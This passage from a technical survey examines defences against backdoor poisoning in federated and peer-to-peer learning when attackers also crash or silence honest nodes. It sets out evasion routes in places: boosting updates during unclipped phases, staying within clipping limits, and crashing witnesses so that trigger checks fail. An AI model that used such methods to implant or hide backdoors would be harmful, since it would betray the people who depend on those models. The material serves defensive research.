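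Two standard defences did much worse. A single limit of 0.25 left attack success at 40 per cent in a later revision of the paper. (The January 2023 version gives 49 per cent in one place and 72 in another, but 72 is also the clean accuracy it reports for that limit, so it may be a misprint.)

A trimmed mean that removed one value from each end left attack success at 100 per cent and cut clean accuracy to 83 per cent. Removing one value from each end was probably not enough. If six of 60 nodes are malicious and placed at random, about 35 per cent of honest nodes with 12 neighbours have at least two malicious neighbours. Placing the malicious nodes centrally makes this more common. The affected nodes can then pass the backdoor on.

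Neither test involved crashes, but the effect of crashes on the two-limit defence is partly predictable. The node divides its own contribution and a malicious neighbour's by the same number, however many updates arrive. The malicious neighbour can therefore never have more than a tenth (0.1/1) of the node's own maximum weight, and two malicious neighbours together can have at most a fifth.

Crashes still remove honest updates that would counteract malicious ones. The figures in the next table are calculated from the measured update lengths for a node with 11 honest neighbours and one malicious one, assuming that all the honest updates point the same way.

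| Limits | Malicious length | Honest total, no crashes | Honest total, six crashes | Ratio of malicious to honest, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.91, then 0.99 |
| 0.25 for all | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.31, then 0.50 |
| 0.1 for neighbours, 1 for the node | 0.1 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.06, then 0.08 |

With two limits, six crashes raise the attacker's relative weight by about a quarter. That weight would reach at most 0.10, even if every honest neighbour crashed. With a single limit of 0.25, the attacker gains far more from the same six crashes.

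Crashes raise the attacker's relative weight less in the first row than in the earlier example, where they doubled it. All updates had equal length in that example, but here the node's own contribution, which crashes can't remove, makes up most of the honest total. If these lengths are right, the change in balance explains little of the gain that Yar and colleagues measured, and faster training becomes a more likely cause. However, they sometimes describe the 3.5 as the length of the local model, not of an update. If it is the model's length, it doesn't belong in the sum, and six crashes would slightly more than double the ratio.

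Crashes also make a node more dependent on its own data. Yar and colleagues chose the limits so that a node and its neighbours would have roughly equal influence. Twelve neighbours can contribute at most 1.2 in total against the node's 1. If crashes leave only six, their maximum falls to 0.6. The lower maximum restrains a backdoor, but a node that lacks examples of some classes would also learn less about them from its neighbours. Yar and colleagues warn that the limits may cause problems on harder tasks and with uneven data.

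For the photographs in CIFAR-10, a later revision adds an early "agreement phase" in which nodes do not clip. A boosted update sent during this phase enters the average at full length, so a combined attacker would do best to attack then. Once clipping begins, it limits new malicious updates, but it also shortens the honest updates needed to remove any backdoor already planted.

Yar and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. Such an attacker could work within the limit and concentrate on parameters that honest training rarely changes. Zhang and colleagues found in their experiments that this made backdoors last longer. The limit of 0.1 also allows a malicious neighbour's contribution to be twice as long as a typical honest neighbour's.

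### Who sets the limit?

In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) criticise the two-limit scheme for depending heavily on well-chosen thresholds without offering a way to choose them. This is slightly harsh, since Yar and colleagues suggest measuring updates in a trial with only honest nodes. But they acknowledge that the operator would have to repeat the trial for every dataset, and in an open network nobody can be sure that the trial's participants are honest.

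ClippedGossip has a similar difficulty. According to *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), its threshold depends on how much of a node's averaging weight goes to malicious neighbours, which the node doesn't know and which crashes can increase.

*Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) proposes a limit that can be computed from the parameters of the problem. Its method, GT-PD, also ignores some links at random, so each neighbour influences a node less often and missing updates become a normal part of training. If a node loses all its links, the isolation itself adds no penalty in the analysis. However, the method's guarantees concern convergence, and a model can converge with a backdoor in it.

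### Minimum numbers of updates and witnesses

A *quorum rule* makes the server or node skip a round unless enough updates arrive. The attacker can then strengthen its position by disabling honest participants, but only up to a point. If it disables too many, training stops.

With plain averaging and strong boosting, that point comes very early. In the earlier example of a node that averages 13 updates, the ratio of malicious to honest weight is 10 to 12. The node has to require at least 12 of the 13 updates to keep the honest weight larger, so two crashes would stop it. If clipping brings the malicious update back to ordinary length, a quorum of seven would keep the ratio at 1 to 6 or lower, and the node could lose six neighbours and continue. Quorum rules therefore make much more sense with clipping.

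Requiring a minimum number of updates per round gives little protection against targeted dropping. In the DBPedia experiment where Severi and colleagues silenced five of the 60 clients, a server that required at least eight of its ten updates in each round would have skipped only about 3 per cent of rounds. The total number of updates was nearly normal, even though the important ones were missing.

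Clipping can also limit the harm from a bad round without skipping it. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests this with only some workers taking part in each round, so malicious workers are sometimes the majority. In those rounds they send $x^0-x^t$, the step that would return the model to its starting point. Without clipping, training did not converge, and in tests with neural networks no robust aggregation rule withstood the attack. With clipping, a malicious majority can move the model only a limited distance, and the model can recover in later rounds. These experiments come close to a combined attack, but workers were absent because of ordinary sampling, and the attack aimed to stop learning instead of planting a backdoor.

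Some defences need a minimum number of nodes to confirm a backdoor. In ARGUS, a system by Biswas and colleagues, each node tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger from every update it receives. Unusual data can make an honest update look suspicious, so the node asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. If the update contains a real backdoor, the triggers they reconstruct should be similar, whereas false alarms should produce unrelated patterns. The node rejects the update only if at least κ others found a similar trigger, and it eventually expels senders that keep failing the check.

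ARGUS reduced attack success from over 70 per cent to below 7 per cent on three image datasets. Its clean accuracy stayed within 5 points of that achieved by a defence that knew which nodes were malicious. Biswas and colleagues assume that every node has at least κ + 1 honest neighbours, and crashes could break that assumption.

Suppose κ is 3 and a malicious node has five honest neighbours. If one of them flags the node's update, the other four can confirm the finding. But if the attacker crashes two of those four, only two confirmations arrive, and the neighbour that correctly flagged the update accepts it. The rule treats a missing reply the same as a reply reporting nothing suspicious.

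The node could instead hold back a flagged update whenever too few witnesses reply. That would stop the attack in this example, but honest updates flagged by mistake would be excluded whenever witnesses were offline. Lowering κ has a different drawback. Biswas and colleagues recommend keeping it above the expected number of malicious nodes, because otherwise those nodes could frame an honest one by inventing matching triggers.

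### Rotating neighbours and finding new ones

An attacker who wants to weaken one node in a fixed network only has to silence that node's neighbours. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, each node instead requests updates from a new random set of peers in every round. Malicious nodes can answer only the peers that ask them, so they can't send their updates to everyone.

In a 60-node network with fixed connections, six crashes can double the malicious share among one node's 12 neighbours, from one in 12 to one in six. If the node instead draws 12 new peers each round and replaces any that don't respond, the same six crashes have much less effect. With three malicious nodes in the network, the expected malicious share among the node's peers rises only from 5.1 to 5.7 per cent. To double it, the attacker would have to disable 30 of the 56 other honest nodes.

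Rotation exposes every node to the attackers. With three malicious nodes placed at random in the fixed network, about half of the honest nodes would have no malicious neighbour, whereas with rotation every honest node would meet at least one in about half of all rounds. Each node would need clipping or another defence to keep the malicious updates it occasionally receives from adding up. Rotation also won't help if the attacker has disabled the few nodes whose training contradicts the backdoor, because drawing new peers doesn't restore the lost data.

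A node can choose peers at random only if malicious nodes have not manipulated its list of candidates. In an *eclipse attack*, malicious nodes recommend each other until a victim's list contains nobody else. *AUPE* (2026) describes protocols that choose peers despite such attacks, and notes that one of them, BASALT, becomes less effective when more than 20 per cent of nodes are malicious. Crashing honest nodes could push a network past that threshold. If 15 of 100 nodes are malicious and the attacker crashes 26 honest ones, the malicious share of the remaining nodes rises to just over 20 per cent. The actual effect would depend on how quickly nodes remove crashed peers from their lists. AUPE itself is intended to work with a larger share of malicious nodes.

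*Fully-Distributed Construction of Byzantine-Resilient Dynamic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) approaches the same problem mathematically, for networks whose connections keep changing. Nodes send out tokens that take short random walks from neighbour to neighbour. Because the walks are short, most stay among well-connected honest nodes and end at an almost uniformly random one. The guarantee covers most honest nodes but not all, so an attacker can still isolate a particular victim in a network that is healthy overall.

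The operator of a central server can look for replacement clients directly. Severi and colleagues suggest recruiting more clients that hold data from a threatened class. This would replace the missing data if the new clients are honest and the operator knows which data it has lost.

### Noticing who is missing

In a small network, a server that tracked absences could soon notice that the same clients kept going silent. If a tenth of selected clients normally drop out at random, a given client has a one in 1,000 chance of missing three selections in a row. If the server selects ten of 60 clients per round, each client is selected about every six rounds, so the server could notice five permanently silenced clients after roughly 18 rounds. Severi and colleagues' attacks on DBPedia lasted 170 rounds or more after the dropping began.

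The server could also check whether the missing clients have something in common. Suppose it has identified the 15 of 60 clients that hold a class, and five clients go silent. If clients dropped out at random, the chance that all five would be holders is about one in 1,800. This test is more sensitive than a simple count, but like UpSampling, it requires sample data for the class.

An attacker can adapt by dropping only some of each client's updates, or by silencing unimportant clients as well to disguise the pattern. Severi and colleagues expect attackers to limit the number of victims, partly because a large loss would not look like normal packet loss. In a network with a million clients, most take part too rarely for the server to learn each one's pattern, so it would have to group them by region or network provider. A regional outage could then be mistaken for an attack. That may be acceptable,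 since the model loses the same data either way.

Most alarms check only incoming updates. *Robust Peer-to-Peer Machine Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2025) gives each node an alarm for groups of malicious neighbours. It goes off when the neighbours' updates are unusually similar, the node trusts most of those neighbours, and the model still performs badly on the node's own data. The node then gives 95 per cent of the weight to its own model for the next ten rounds.

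In tests on 50 nodes with an average of four neighbours each, the full defence detected over 90 per cent of malicious neighbours in every scenario. A simpler version that relied only on how far each update differed from the others detected over 65 per cent when one neighbour was malicious, 42 per cent when 40 per cent of neighbours were, and 18 per cent when all were.

Crashes could move a node from the easiest of these scenarios to the hardest. If a node has three honest neighbours and one malicious one, and the three honest ones crash, only the malicious one remains. It would then be sensible for the node to rely on its own model, but a backdoor might not cause it to do so, because the third condition requires poor performance on the node's own data, which contain no trigger. Bouhaddi and Adi report accuracy, loss and detection rates, but not how often a trigger worked.

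### Getting honest updates through

The defences described so far all allow some honest updates to be lost. Better routing could prevent this. If a client sends its update along two independent paths and the attacker blocks each with a probability of 50 per cent, the update is lost only a quarter of the time. An attacker who has compromised only one router cannot block the update if one of the paths avoids that router.

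Extra paths help less when they share a weak point. For example, a jammer beside a phone blocks the wireless link that all the phone's paths use, and a crashed machine sends nothing along any path. Routing also delivers malicious updates as reliably as honest ones, so it can restore the original balance between them but not improve it.

Severi and colleagues name three network-level measures: monitoring paths for faults, building overlays that survive attacks, and securing the routing protocols. They consider these generally ineffective against an attacker who stealthily drops chosen updates, and point out that the owner of a learning system often doesn't control the network. They did not test any of the three measures.

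### Tests of each defence

In the table, "not examined" means that the assessment above rests on calculation or on a method's stated assumptions, and not on an experiment.

| Defence | Malicious updates alone | Missing honest updates alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with a server (Severi and colleagues) | Yes, reduced the damage | Yes, little sign of benefit | Yes, partial protection at best |
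| UpSampling (Severi and colleagues) | No | Yes, recovered much of the accuracy | Yes, failed |
| Clipping plus UpSampling (Severi and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, strong on DBPedia and weaker on EMNIST; no trigger |
| Two clipping limits (Yar and colleagues) | Yes, backdoor success 0% | No | No |
| Trimmed mean, one value per end (Yar and colleagues) | Yes, backdoor success 100% | No | No |
| Trigger detection by neighbours (Biswas and colleagues) | Yes, backdoor success below 7% | Not examined | Not examined |
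| Clipping with partial participation (*Theoretical Foundations*) | Not examined | Not examined | Yes, but absences were random and the attack planted no backdoor |
| Reputation and group alarm (Bouhaddi and Adi) | Yes, but no trigger results | No | No |
| Minimum number of updates | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Rotating neighbours | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Alarms for suspicious absences | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
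| Resilient routing | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
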